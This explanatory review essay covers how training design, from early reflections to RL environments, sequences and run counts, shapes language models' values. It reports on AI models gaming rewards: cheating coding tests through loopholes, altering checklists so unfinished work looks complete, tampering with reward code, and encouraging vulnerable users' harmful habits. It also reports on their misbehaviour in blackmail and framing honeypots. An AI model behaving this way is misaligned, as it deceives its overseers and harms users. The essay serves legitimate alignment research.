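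Late training is also much easier to revise. A full pretraining run of the three-billion-parameter model took Minder and colleagues about 6,300 hours of processor time. The late phase with its reflections took 1,900, which more efficient packing of the documents would have reduced. Writing the reflections took a further 13,000 hours. A developer who rewrote the constitution would need new reflections in either case, but would also have to pretrain the model again if the reflections were introduced early. Trying many versions of a dataset, as Kutasov and colleagues did, would hardly be possible if each version needed its own pretraining run.

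However, values that developers add late can weaken with further training. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a model that had learned compassion for animals in midtraining scored 60.2% on a test of that trait. After fine-tuning on a general set of helpful answers, it scored 35.7%. After fine-tuning on code instead, it scored 65.2%, which was not a significant change. The test had only 30 questions, but the drop after the helpful answers was far larger than chance would explain. The paper didn't include a model that had learned compassion earlier, so it doesn't show whether early values last longer. Chemistry training also weakened the effect of the early reflections.

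Minder and colleagues go further and conclude that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. Anthropic's advice data seem to contradict this, but Claude may have already read so much about ethics in ordinary pretraining text that the advice only had to select values it knew. That would weaken the practical case for starting early. If ordinary text already contains the values a developer wants, good post-training may be enough to bring them out, at least in a large model.

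The small models in the experiment may have needed the reflections because they had learned much less from their text. If so, the advantage of an early start should eventually shrink as models grow, but the results at two sizes point the other way. It is also possible that the late version needed more reflections. Minder and colleagues gave it only one amount at each size, so the data-efficiency ratio between early and late reflections is unknown. The ratio could be modest, in which case a developer would gladly add more late reflections to avoid repeating pretraining, or it could be undefined because no number of late reflections would match the effect of the early ones.

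## How does the design of a reinforcement learning environment shape behaviour?

A researcher who trains a model on documents or conversations can change their content while keeping their number the same. This is harder in reinforcement learning because the developer supplies only the environment, and the model writes the responses it learns from. Changing the environment's prompts or reward rule, for example, can lead the model to try different responses and earn rewards for different ones, so two runs with the same number of prompts may train on very different text.

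### One training step

Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and a grader gives each one a reward, rᵢ. The training software converts the rewards into advantages,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean reward of the responses to that prompt and σ is their standard deviation. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

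Suppose a user hopes to hear that it's fine to start smoking to stay thin, and the grader predicts how this user would rate each response out of ten.

| Response | Rating | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss smoking | 3 | −0.95 |
| Lists the health risks | 4 | −0.48 |
| Suggests seeing a doctor | 4 | −0.48 |
| Asks about the pressure to be thin | 5 | 0 |
| Encourages the user to start | 9 | +1.91 |

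This update mainly strengthens encouragement. But suppose the model had listed the health risks a second time instead of encouraging the user, and got another 4. The mean would then be 4, and the response that asks a question would have the highest advantage, +1.58. The same prompt and grader would then teach the model to ask questions. If all five ratings were equal, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

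What a model learns depends on what it already tends to do. If it encourages smoking in 1% of its responses, a group of five responses has about a 5% chance of including encouragement, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance. Sampling more responses per prompt therefore provides more data, but also gives a rare behaviour more chances to earn a reward. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small models on coding tasks with 16 to 64 responses per prompt and found that cheating took over sooner with more responses.

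Earlier training can supply the behaviour that the rewards then strengthen. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models learned to cheat from fine-tuning data in which only 1% of the examples contained cheating, and the cheating resurfaced during reinforcement learning. But the initial rate of cheating doesn't reliably predict what follows. Deng and colleagues found that a model that cheated more before training could take longer to reach a 50% cheating rate.

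The number of examples is also ambiguous. A run with 600 prompts and five responses to each has 3,000 responses, but only the prompts whose responses earn unequal rewards contribute to learning. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tracked the share of such prompts while training a model to sort lists of numbers. When the difficulty was fixed at a low level, the share eventually fell to zero, so new problems no longer contributed to learning, although the environment could still generate any number of them.

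### Eleven models in three environments

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) compares three environments while keeping the number of prompts and responses fixed. It adapts the environments from work by Marcus Williams and colleagues, who found that models trained on user feedback learn to identify the users who reward harmful responses.

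| Environment | The model's role | Typical request | Sign that a user rewards bad answers | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Therapy chatbot | Help with an ongoing problem, such as drinking | Notes describing the user as easily persuaded | Encouraging the problem |
| General advice | Friendly chatbot | Whether to start something harmful, such as smoking | A message that seeks approval | Encouraging the user to start |
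| Political questions | Helpful, honest assistant | An opinion on a policy | A message with firm political views | Siding with the user |

In each environment, half the prompts came from what Eshuijs and colleagues call gameable users, who reward bad answers. The other users prefer cautious advice or balanced answers. Llama 3.1 8B played the users and rated each response by predicting the user's satisfaction, so a response could also earn a high rating through its tone or by engaging with the user's situation.

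The researchers trained 11 chat models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen1.5, Gemma, Llama and Yi families. Each run had 600 prompts with five responses each, over 300 steps, and they repeated each combination of model and environment with three seeds. A separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the responses from 1 to 10 for harmful exploitation, written here as H. The gap at training step t is

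gap(t) = H for gameable users − H for other users.

A positive gap means that the model gives worse answers to the people who reward worse answers. Eshuijs and colleagues smoothed the scores over ten steps and took the largest gap in each run. They ranked the models by this gap and compared that ranking with the rankings by size and by general capability. For size, a correlation of +1 would mean that a larger model always had a larger gap, and −1 that it always had a smaller one.

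| Environment | Correlation of gap with size | Correlation of gap with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| General advice | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | +0.76 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy environment and more harmful in the political and general advice environments. Since the same models had the same amount of training in each, the reversal must come from the environments. The political result is fragile, because leaving out a single model can lower the correlation between size and harm to 0.12. The therapy correlation stayed below −0.8 and the general advice correlation never fell below 0.60, whichever model the researchers left out.

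The amount of training still mattered for at least one model. In the therapy environment, the four-billion-parameter Qwen showed no increase in harmful exploitation during the first half of training. Its exploitation gap then rose sharply and ended up larger than those of the two smaller Qwen models. Researchers using only 300 prompts would have classed it as safe.

In therapy, the larger models resisted exploitation without giving up rewards. Their best-rated answers to gameable users earned high ratings with little encouragement of harm. Asking the user questions also predicted higher ratings in therapy and general advice, while warnings and refusals predicted lower ones. For gameable users, the harm score alone explained about 65% of the variation in ratings on political questions, 29% in general advice and 5% in therapy. This doesn't prove that the therapy environment rewarded harm less,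 because the models there may have written fewer harmful responses.

### Turning general advice into therapy

Therapy and general advice have much in common, yet the effect of size was opposite. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general advice environment in three steps, keeping each change when they made the next:

1. They described the chatbot as a therapist, both to the model and to the grader.
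2. They added notes to the model's prompt that described the user as vulnerable and easily influenced by the chatbot.
3. They drew all user messages from the same pool, so that gameable users no longer had a different writing style.

The therapist role alone removed the link between larger models and larger gaps. The notes moved the correlation slightly towards the negative value found in therapy, but the results varied widely. The correlation came close to the one in therapy only once the writing styles were the same. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution, such as a therapist's role, but are also better at detecting and exploiting an approval-seeking tone.

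The explanation is plausible, but the steps do not fully separate the causes. The researchers never equalised the writing styles without also making the chatbot a therapist, so equalising the styles might have been enough by itself. Telling the grader that the chatbot was a therapist may also have changed which responses earned high ratings.

Using a correlation as the outcome has another problem. It can turn negative either because large models become safer or because small ones become more harmful, and a developer would want to know which. The correlation also doesn't measure the average level of harm.

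### Did size or safety training protect the larger models?

Larger chat models might resist harmful rewards because they are more capable or because safety training has had a stronger effect on them. To separate these explanations, Eshuijs and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, that had not been through chat training. In the therapy environment, both developed large gaps, similar to those of the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation. Size alone therefore did not protect the two models. Safety training may not explain the difference, however, because chat training teaches more than safety, and the test covered only two models without chat training.

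In the smoking example, safety training makes encouragement so rare that it seldom appears among the five responses. Williams and colleagues had used a method that gave rare behaviour more influence. They collected 160 conversations, one per prompt, and trained on the ten rated highest and the ten rated lowest, so a single harmful response that a user loved could easily get into the top ten. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that methods like this, and fine-tuning on other models' responses, bypass the protection, but they trained only with GRPO.

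The protection was hard to detect in advance. In the therapy environment, the Qwen chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a gap of zero but ended with very different gaps. Most existing safety tests did not predict the outcome either. Models that did better on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's opinions, developed smaller gaps in general advice (a correlation of −0.87), but the test had no significant relationship with the gap in therapy.

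The simulated users are the study's weakest part. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated a sample of the same responses as a user would, it came within one point of Llama's rating only 12% of the time, so training with another simulated user might have produced different behaviour. The harm scores are more reliable, because GPT-4.1 mini's rankings agreed with those of three human raters about as well as the raters' rankings agreed with one another. However, a model can become equally harmful to everyone without the gap showing it. The models are also small and several generations old, and it is unknown whether the reversal occurs in today's largest ones.

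### The same problems with and without loopholes

A change to the reward rule can also determine whether training produces a broad disposition. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. In one version of the environment, the model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. The system prompt contained hints about these loopholes. In the other version, the researchers had closed them. Each training run made one pass through the problems, in only 24 updates.

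Jose and Stastny then tested the models with an automated audit and two honeypots, one about blackmail and one about framing a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat were more misaligned on these tests, while training without the loopholes did not increase misalignment. Both kinds of training used the same number of problems, so the number can't explain the difference. Some models trained with open loopholes never learned to cheat, and they did not become more misaligned either, so the loopholes had an effect only when a model found them and earned rewards from them.

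As in Anthropic's experiments, an instruction that presented cheating as acceptable largely prevented the wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model this idea before reinforcement learning, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a way to help developers find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of cheating, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had not trained on the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. Training on the documents also made the model learn to cheat sooner.

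In Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiment, the documents about Claude's constitution had a lasting benefit, but the rewards favoured harmless behaviour. Jose and Stastny rewarded the behaviour whose wider effects they hoped to prevent. The two sets of documents also taught different things, so the rewards may not fully explain the different outcomes. Even so, good results in one environment don't guarantee that what a model learned earlier will hold in another.

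### Tools that the model does not need

Kutasov and colleagues made a much smaller change to Anthropic's safety environments. They started from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4 after supervised fine-tuning. The ordinary environments consisted mainly of harmful requests and jailbreak attempts, with a short system prompt or none. For some of the training, they kept the users' messages but added unneeded tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described situations where helping with the harmful request might seem acceptable.

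Mixing these versions with the ordinary ones made the honeypot scores improve faster during training. The results section calls the gain "small but significant", while the introduction says the environments "substantially" reduced misalignment. The more modest description is safer because it comes with the details of the comparison. Faster improvement means the data-efficiency ratio was above 1 during the run, but longer training in the ordinary environments might have reached the same scores.

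Kutasov and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity, but it might instead come from resemblance to the test, because the honeypots also have tools and detailed system prompts. They reply that the new environments were still quite unlike the honeypots, since a human user was always present and the model never had to act on its own. The researchers added tools and varied the prompts at the same time, so a comparison with equally varied prompts but no tools would help settle this and show which change mattered.

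### More environments or more practice in each?

The idea that varied environments shape an agent's goal is older than the use of reinforcement learning for chatbots. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end. They could still avoid obstacles, but they had learned to go to the end of the level rather than get the coin. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation.

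More levels of the original kind could not correct the mistake, because both goals earned the same reward in every one of them. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much less common. However, this was a simple game, and the researchers knew which two goals they needed to separate.

For language models, the closest comparisons between variety and quantity measure skills. Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments that generate problems such as sorting, multiplication and Sudoku and adjust the difficulty as the model improves. They trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of these environments under the same conditions, then tested them on 50 other environments not used in training. Accuracy rose with the number of environments for every model. Even a single environment could produce unlimited new problems, so the models trained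 on only one were not held back by a shortage of distinct examples.

They also continued training a small reasoning model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems. About 1,100 hours of processor time in the 400 environments raised its average score by 3.37 percentage points, while more than three times as much training on the original problems raised it by only 0.49 points. However, the model had already practised the original problems extensively, and the comparison did not include an equal supply of new problems of the same kind.

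Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* that adding environments can also make a model worse. Their 200 environments required models to interpret images as well as text. With total computation fixed, performance rose and fell irregularly as they added environments. They then chose 30 using a score that is higher for environments that exercise new abilities and lower for those that resemble or conflict with environments already chosen. Two environments conflict if their gradients point in opposing directions, so that learning one undoes some of what the model learned from the other.

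The table shows results for a four-billion-parameter model on environments it had not seen in training. The scores are success rates for single-turn tasks and scaled rewards for multi-turn tasks.

| Training environments | One turn | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 sampled evenly across categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen by the score | 21.0 | 12.2 |

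Avoiding conflict was especially important. Without that part of the score, the average improvement over the untrained model on these unseen environments fell from 40% to 3%. Training on 200 environments under a fixed budget also gives the model less practice in each one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may have needed longer training, so the larger set might do better with a larger budget.

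The conflict with Zeng and colleagues' result may come from the images. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the images in a set of environments with text, training on all of them together lowered performance by only 1.3% compared with training a separate model for each. With images, the drop was 10.7%. Zeng and colleagues used only text and adjusted the difficulty of each environment separately, which may also have kept joint training from lowering performance.

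*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) gives further evidence that variety helps in text environments. Llama 3.1 8B did better on mathematics tests after training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four coding environments than after training on 25,000 real programming problems. The synthetic set was smaller, so the number of problems can't explain the result, but the content of the two sets differed in more than variety.

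These findings may not apply to dispositions. A model that learns to sort lists can become better at Sudoku because both require careful steps. Honesty learned in one environment might not carry over as easily to another that rewards lying. Two environments could also teach compatible skills but reward conflicting dispositions, such as agreeing with the user and correcting the user. Among these studies, only Anthropic's test with unused tools varied safety environments and measured misbehaviour, and its gain was small.

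### Sequences of environments

The effects of one environment can also carry over to another. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a sequence of increasingly serious ways to earn undeserved rewards. The sequence began with flattering users' political views and progressed to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had not had during training. The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 attempts.

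The rate is only about 0.14%, but the model had generalised from mild exploits to a much more serious one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats the result as evidence that training with a flawed grader can give a model a general habit of exploiting rewards. The comparison does not show that the sequence was essential, because the model trained without it also had less practice at exploiting rewards. To isolate the effect of order, the researchers would have had to train another model on the same environments mixed together.

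Later work suggests that broad misbehaviour does not require such a sequence. The survey describes models that learned from demonstrations of harmless-looking cheats and then exploited new tasks. Jose and Stastny produced broad misbehaviour with only one environment and about a hundred problems. But their test differed from Denison's, so a gradual sequence may still make reward tampering itself more likely.

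Deng and colleagues provide a cleaner test of order, though within a single type of task. They recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with loopholes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They measured when cheating began, defined as the first step at which at least half the responses were cheats. From a small number of these runs, they built a simulator that gives each prompt a probability of producing a correct answer, a cheat or something else. At every simulated step, it draws responses from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using learned estimates of how training changes them. Rewarding a cheat on one problem can therefore make cheating more likely on others.

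The researchers used the simulator to search for safer orders of the same problems, then tested them in real training. The selected orders delayed the onset of cheating by 96.6% and improved performance on the tasks. Moving from easy problems to hard ones, as is usually advised for a curriculum, made cheating worse, possibly because the model has few other ways to earn a reward when it reaches problems it can't solve. However, the same would be true if the hard problems came first.

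Putting the same problems in a better order therefore allowed nearly twice as much training before cheating took over. More training is a risk in this setting, so the benefit is extra time rather than fewer examples. The delay helps only if the developer stops training before cheating sets in or closes the loopholes in the meantime.

Chance also makes such comparisons difficult. Deng and colleagues used five runs of a training setup to predict the median onset in five other runs of the same setup, and the average error was 23.5%. Researchers who train only once in each environment could easily mistake an ordinary difference between runs for an effect of the design.

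## What experiment would separate design from quantity?

Pham and colleagues came close to a fair comparison by testing three ways of choosing safety examples, each at seven sample counts. A grid like this can show whether a better design still helps when there is more data. But their three methods drew on the same pool of responses, so the designs hardly differed. A more informative grid would vary the content, context and order of the examples as well as their number, and repeat each combination often enough to separate real effects from chance.

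### A grid of training runs

Suppose researchers want to make a chat model less likely to misbehave on honeypots. They have 16,000 scenarios that tempt an assistant to do something unethical, and a large stock of ordinary conversations. They could proceed as follows:

1. One language model writes two answers of equal length to each scenario. Both refuse the unethical option, but one gives reasons and the other only describes what the assistant will do instead.
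2. Each run uses 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 scenarios. The researchers draw the smaller sets afresh for every run, because two sets of the same size can have very different effects.
3. Half of the runs add an instruction to behave ethically to the training prompts. If good behaviour follows the same logic as bad behaviour in the inoculation experiments, this should weaken the lesson.
4. Half of the runs present the scenarios before the ordinary conversations, and half present them afterwards.
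5. Every run starts from the same model and makes 2,000 updates with 16 examples each, half of them scenarios. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, follows the same schedule each time.
6. The researchers test every model without the instruction, in situations they chose before training began.

Three sizes, two kinds of answer, two contexts and two orders make 24 combinations. Each factor also needs a control that isolates it. The table includes the stage of training, but testing that needs a separate experiment because each run would have to repeat pretraining.

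| Factor | Comparison | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 scenarios | The same number of updates and trained tokens |
| Content | Answers with or without reasons | The same scenarios, writer and answer length |
| Context | An ethical instruction or none | Irrelevant text of the same length in place of the instruction |
| Order | Scenarios first or last | The same examples in several random shuffles |
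| Stage | Pretraining or later | The same loss-carrying tokens, moved to another point |

The random shuffles show how much results differ between arbitrary orders, and a deliberate order has to make a bigger difference than that. If a small set is repeated, the researchers should also decide whether to reshuffle it on every pass, because this determined whether LeDoux's network learned to add.

Minder and colleagues placed the same set of loss-carrying tokens, those whose prediction errors count towards the loss, either throughout pretraining or at its end. In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, by contrast, a later start also meant less safety data. Choosing which tokens count towards the loss can also remove material without disturbing anything else. In one control model, Minder and colleagues ignored the loss on harmful documents instead of deleting them, so its batches still matched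 those of the other control.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, applied this control to single tokens. They trained chess models on game records, keeping every move in the text but removing 90% of the moves that answer a check from the loss. The models then took longer to learn to get out of check. Removing random moves from the loss at the same density caused no delay, so the cause was less training on answers to check rather than less training overall.

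### Why the number of examples never changes alone

Researchers who change the number of examples must also change the number of passes, the number of updates or what else the model trains on. The table shows these three options for the scenario experiment.

| Method | 1,000 scenarios | 4,000 scenarios | 16,000 scenarios | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the smaller sets | 16 passes | 4 passes | 1 pass | Repetition |
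| Make one pass and stop | 125 updates | 500 updates | 2,000 updates | Length of training |
| Make one pass and fill up with ordinary conversations | 31,000 conversations | 28,000 conversations | 16,000 conversations | Share of scenarios |

The grid uses repetition because it keeps the updates constant. A few extra runs with the other two methods would show how much the choice matters.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared them with models trained on secure code. Training took one pass of 43 updates. After eight updates, DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, showed no significant misalignment, although it had already learned at least 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train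 after the model has mastered its task. But eight updates of 128 examples cover only about 1,000 distinct examples, so misalignment may depend on the number of distinct examples rather than the number of updates. Training for 43 updates on the same 1,000 examples would distinguish the two explanations.

The number of distinct examples apparently didn't determine how competent the chess models became. Marosi and Antal gave every answer to a check a tenth of its normal weight in the loss, and the models became as competent as those trained on a tenth of the answers at full weight. The first group had ten times as many distinct examples but the same total weight. If values behaved like this, repeating 1,000 scenarios 16 times would work nearly as well as using 16,000.

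### Other confounds

| Confound | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Examples differ in tokens | Match the length of the answers and report trained tokens beside examples |
| Small sets get more passes | Add one-pass runs filled up with ordinary conversations |
| Data arrive at different learning rates | Keep the rate constant while the material under comparison is in use |
| The latest data dominate the test | End every run with the same mixed phase and test before and after it |
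| One set has better responses | Use one writer, and have raters who don't know the design match the quality |
| Tests resemble the training data | Choose near and distant tests in advance and report them separately |

Answer length alone produced the apparent immunity to bad advice that Rao and colleagues first observed. The learning rate can be just as misleading. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the usual rate, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. So if one design presents its examples when the rate is high and another when it is close to zero, the schedule alone could make their results differ.

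The choice of test questions also needs care. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study of emergent misalignment selected its eight standard questions after seeing the answers, because they were interesting. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions, compared with 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The judge's cut-off matters less for comparisons. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied it from 50 to 90, which changed the misalignment rates but not the overall pattern before and after fine-tuning.

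A new design might also make a model learn everything faster, including good values. Marosi and Antal tested for this kind of general advantage with a false rule of chess. They applied one fixed scrambling to the labels of the moves that answer a check, and an untrained model took almost exactly as long to learn the resulting rule as the real one. Models that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the real one, so their advantage was mostly specific to real chess. An equivalent test for values would use an arbitrary habit, such as mentioning a colour in every answer, that under the old design takes as many examples to learn as honesty. If the new design speeds up both equally, it has improved learning in general.

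### A worked example

In this hypothetical experiment with invented numbers, researchers train models under two designs, using 1,000 or 4,000 examples, and measure the percentage of tests on which the models misbehave.

| | 1,000 examples | 4,000 examples | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| New design | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Effect of the new design | −12 | −6 | |

On average, the new design lowers misbehaviour by (12 + 6)/2 = 9 points, and quadrupling the data lowers it by (8 + 2)/2 = 5 points. The interaction measures how far the effect of one factor depends on the other:

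interaction = (6 − 12) − (8 − 20) = +6 points.

With four times as much data, the new design's advantage falls from 12 points to 6. A developer who looked only at the average of 9 would underestimate the advantage with a small dataset and overestimate it with a large one.

However, the size of an interaction depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or proportions. Under the new design, the model misbehaves 40% as often as under the old one at 1,000 examples and 50% as often at 4,000, so the proportional advantage shrinks only slightly. The researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, because this table fits both "more data erases half the benefit" and "the benefit hardly depends on data."

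To calculate the data-efficiency ratio, they need to know how many examples the old design would take to reach 8%. Its rate fell by 8 points over two doublings of the data, or 4 points per doubling. If it keeps falling at that pace, it follows a straight line in the logarithm of the data size:

rate = 20 − 4 log₂(n/1,000).

At 8,000 examples, three doublings of 1,000, this gives 20 − 12 = 8%. The new design reaches 8% with 1,000 examples, so k is 8.

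The trouble is that nobody has trained a model with 8,000 examples, and any number of curves pass through two points.

| Curve through 20% and 12% | Examples needed for 8% | k |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line: 20 − 4 log₂(n/1,000) | 8,000 | 8 |
| Power law: 20(n/1,000)^−0.37 | about 12,000 | 12 |
| Levels off at 10%: 10 + 10(n/1,000)^−1.16 | no number is enough | undefined |

The straight line must fail eventually, since it reaches zero misbehaviour at 32,000 examples and goes negative after that. Even if it is right at 8,000, small measurement errors change k a lot. If the old design's rate at 4,000 examples were 14% instead of 12%, k would be 16, and if it were 10%, k would be about 5. k also varies along the line. The old design would need about 11,300 examples to match the 6% that the new one reaches with 4,000, which makes k only 2.8 there. Training the old design with 8,000 and 16,000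 examples would let the researchers estimate k by interpolating between measured points.

### How many runs?

Researchers can ask a trained model thousands of questions, but all the answers come from one training run. Suppose one model under each design answers 1,000 questions, and the misbehaviour rates are 20% and 16%. If the answers are treated as independent, the p-value is about 0.02, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the two models had the same true rate. The models may well differ. But if runs of the same design vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, two runs will differ by at least 4 points about half the time, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about the designs.

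Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model with two seeds and tested each version separately for misalignment. Only two of the 12 models were significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three more were with one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the alignment score (out of 10) was 2.06 points lower than the secure-code model's with one seed, which was highly significant, and 0.99 points lower with the other, which was not significant.

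The training run should therefore be the unit of replication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends summarising each independent run as a single number and comparing only those numbers. It treats 10 seeds as a practical minimum and 30 as comfortable.

The number of runs needed depends on four quantities: the standard deviation between runs (σ), the smallest difference worth detecting (δ), the risk of a false alarm, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For two designs,

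runs per arm = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ².

A 5% false-alarm rate gives z₁ = 1.96, and 80% power gives z₂ = 0.84. If σ and δ are both 4 points, each arm needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 16 runs.

An interaction is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences. It combines the errors of four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance:

runs per cell = 4(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ² ≈ 32.

Detecting a 4-point interaction in a two-by-two experiment thus takes 128 runs, whereas detecting a 4-point difference between two designs takes 32. Detecting the 6-point interaction in the invented example would take about 14 runs per cell. Confirming that more data lowers misbehaviour by 2 points under the new design would take about 63 runs per arm.

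The grid of 24 combinations needs 192 runs, eight for each combination, and the same runs can be used to test every factor. To see whether reasons matter more in small datasets, the researchers would compare the smallest and largest sizes under both kinds of answer, averaging over the two contexts and two orders. Each of those four groups contains 32 runs. But testing many effects raises the chance of at least one false alarm. A simple correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With three tests, this raises the requirement for a simple comparison from 16 runs per arm to 21.

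Current practice falls well short of this. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* repeats most of its experiments with three seeds, which is typical of the field. If σ were 4 points, three runs per arm would give 80% power only for differences of about 12 points or more. Training on insecure code or bad advice often has larger effects than that, so three runs are enough to show that it changes a model, but not to rank two designs that both work.

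A comparison with few seeds can also show a difference that isn't real. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two reinforcement learning algorithms that perform equally well, using five seeds each, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031).

More test questions can't make up for missing runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in simulated grid worlds, separates variation between training runs from variation between test items and from chance in each attempt. Adapted to a chat model with s runs per arm, q questions and r answers to each question, the variance of an arm's average is

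σ²(run)/s + σ²(question)/q + σ²(run × question)/(sq) + σ²(answer)/(sqr).

The second term cancels in a comparison if both arms are tested on the same questions. Asking more questions shrinks the last two terms but not the first, which only more runs can reduce.

All these numbers depend on σ, which researchers must estimate from a pilot. If five pilot runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4 to 11.5, and the required number of runs per arm anywhere from 6 to 130. It is safer to plan for a larger σ than the pilot estimate.

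### Separating order from starting weights

One random seed often controls both the order of the training examples and the starting values of the parameters, so a test of the effect of order needs a separate seed for each. This also applies to fine-tuning, since the small set of parameters that researchers add to a finished model usually starts from random values.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of starting values and the order of training examples in BERT, an older language model, on four classification tasks. Only the final layer, with 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters, started from random values. They trained the model with every combination of 25 sets of starting values and 25 orders on three tasks, and 15 of each on the fourth, for 2,100 runs in total. They found that starting values and order contributed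 about equally to the variation in scores.

On the paraphrase recognition task, their scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across all runs, and still 5.8 or 5.9 when either the starting values or the order stayed fixed. If each factor had independently supplied half the variance, fixing one would have lowered the standard deviation to about 4.3. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from particular combinations of the two, including some in which training failed altogether. Researchers who fix the starting values and train once with each order would see nearly as much chance variation as if they had varied both.

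This also limits the benefit of pairing, which means running both designs with the same seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* did this for its two kinds of agent, using 30 seeds. Pairing reduces the number of runs needed only if a seed that raises misbehaviour under one design tends to raise it under the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired runs, 8 pairs would give the same precision as 16 unpaired runs per arm. In Dodge and colleagues' data, the starting values alone explain only about a tenth of the variance, so sharing them would reduce the number of runs only slightly.

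In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the 410-million-parameter runs, where the loss suddenly jumped and performance suffered. In an experiment with three seeds per arm, one such failure could decide the result, so researchers should set a rule in advance for excluding runs, based on the loss rather than the behaviour they are studying.

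Models with similar accuracy disagreed on many individual questions. On two science tests, agreement between seeds was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If dispositions vary in the same way, two models could misbehave equally often but in different situations. Van der Wal and colleagues measured gender bias, which is closer to a disposition than accuracy is, and found that it varied a lot between seeds. They suspect this variation comes more from unreliable bias tests than from real differences between the models.

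The training software in these runs shuffles whole documents and then joins them into pieces of fixed length, so a new seed changes both the order of the pieces and which documents share a piece. To test order alone, researchers would have to cut the text into pieces before shuffling them.

The PolyPythias also include 160-million-parameter runs that vary only the starting weights or only the data order. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used three runs of each kind to study which texts matter at which point in training. They define the influence of a batch as the amount by which its update brings the model closer to its final parameters θ\*:

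influence = ‖θ\* − θ(before)‖² − ‖θ\* − θ(after)‖².

The kinds of text with the least and most influence followed nearly the same course when only the starting weights changed, and varied somewhat more when the data order changed. With three runs of each kind, this only hints that data order matters more than starting weights. The result is also about parameters, and two models with different parameters can still behave alike.

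### Small models as a guide to large ones

Sixteen runs per arm may be practical for fine-tuning, but not for pretraining. At about 6,300 hours of processor time per run, two arms of 16 runs with Minder and colleagues' larger model would take about 200,000 hours. Researchers could run the full grid on small models and check a few of its cells on a large one, provided that results from small models carry over to large ones.

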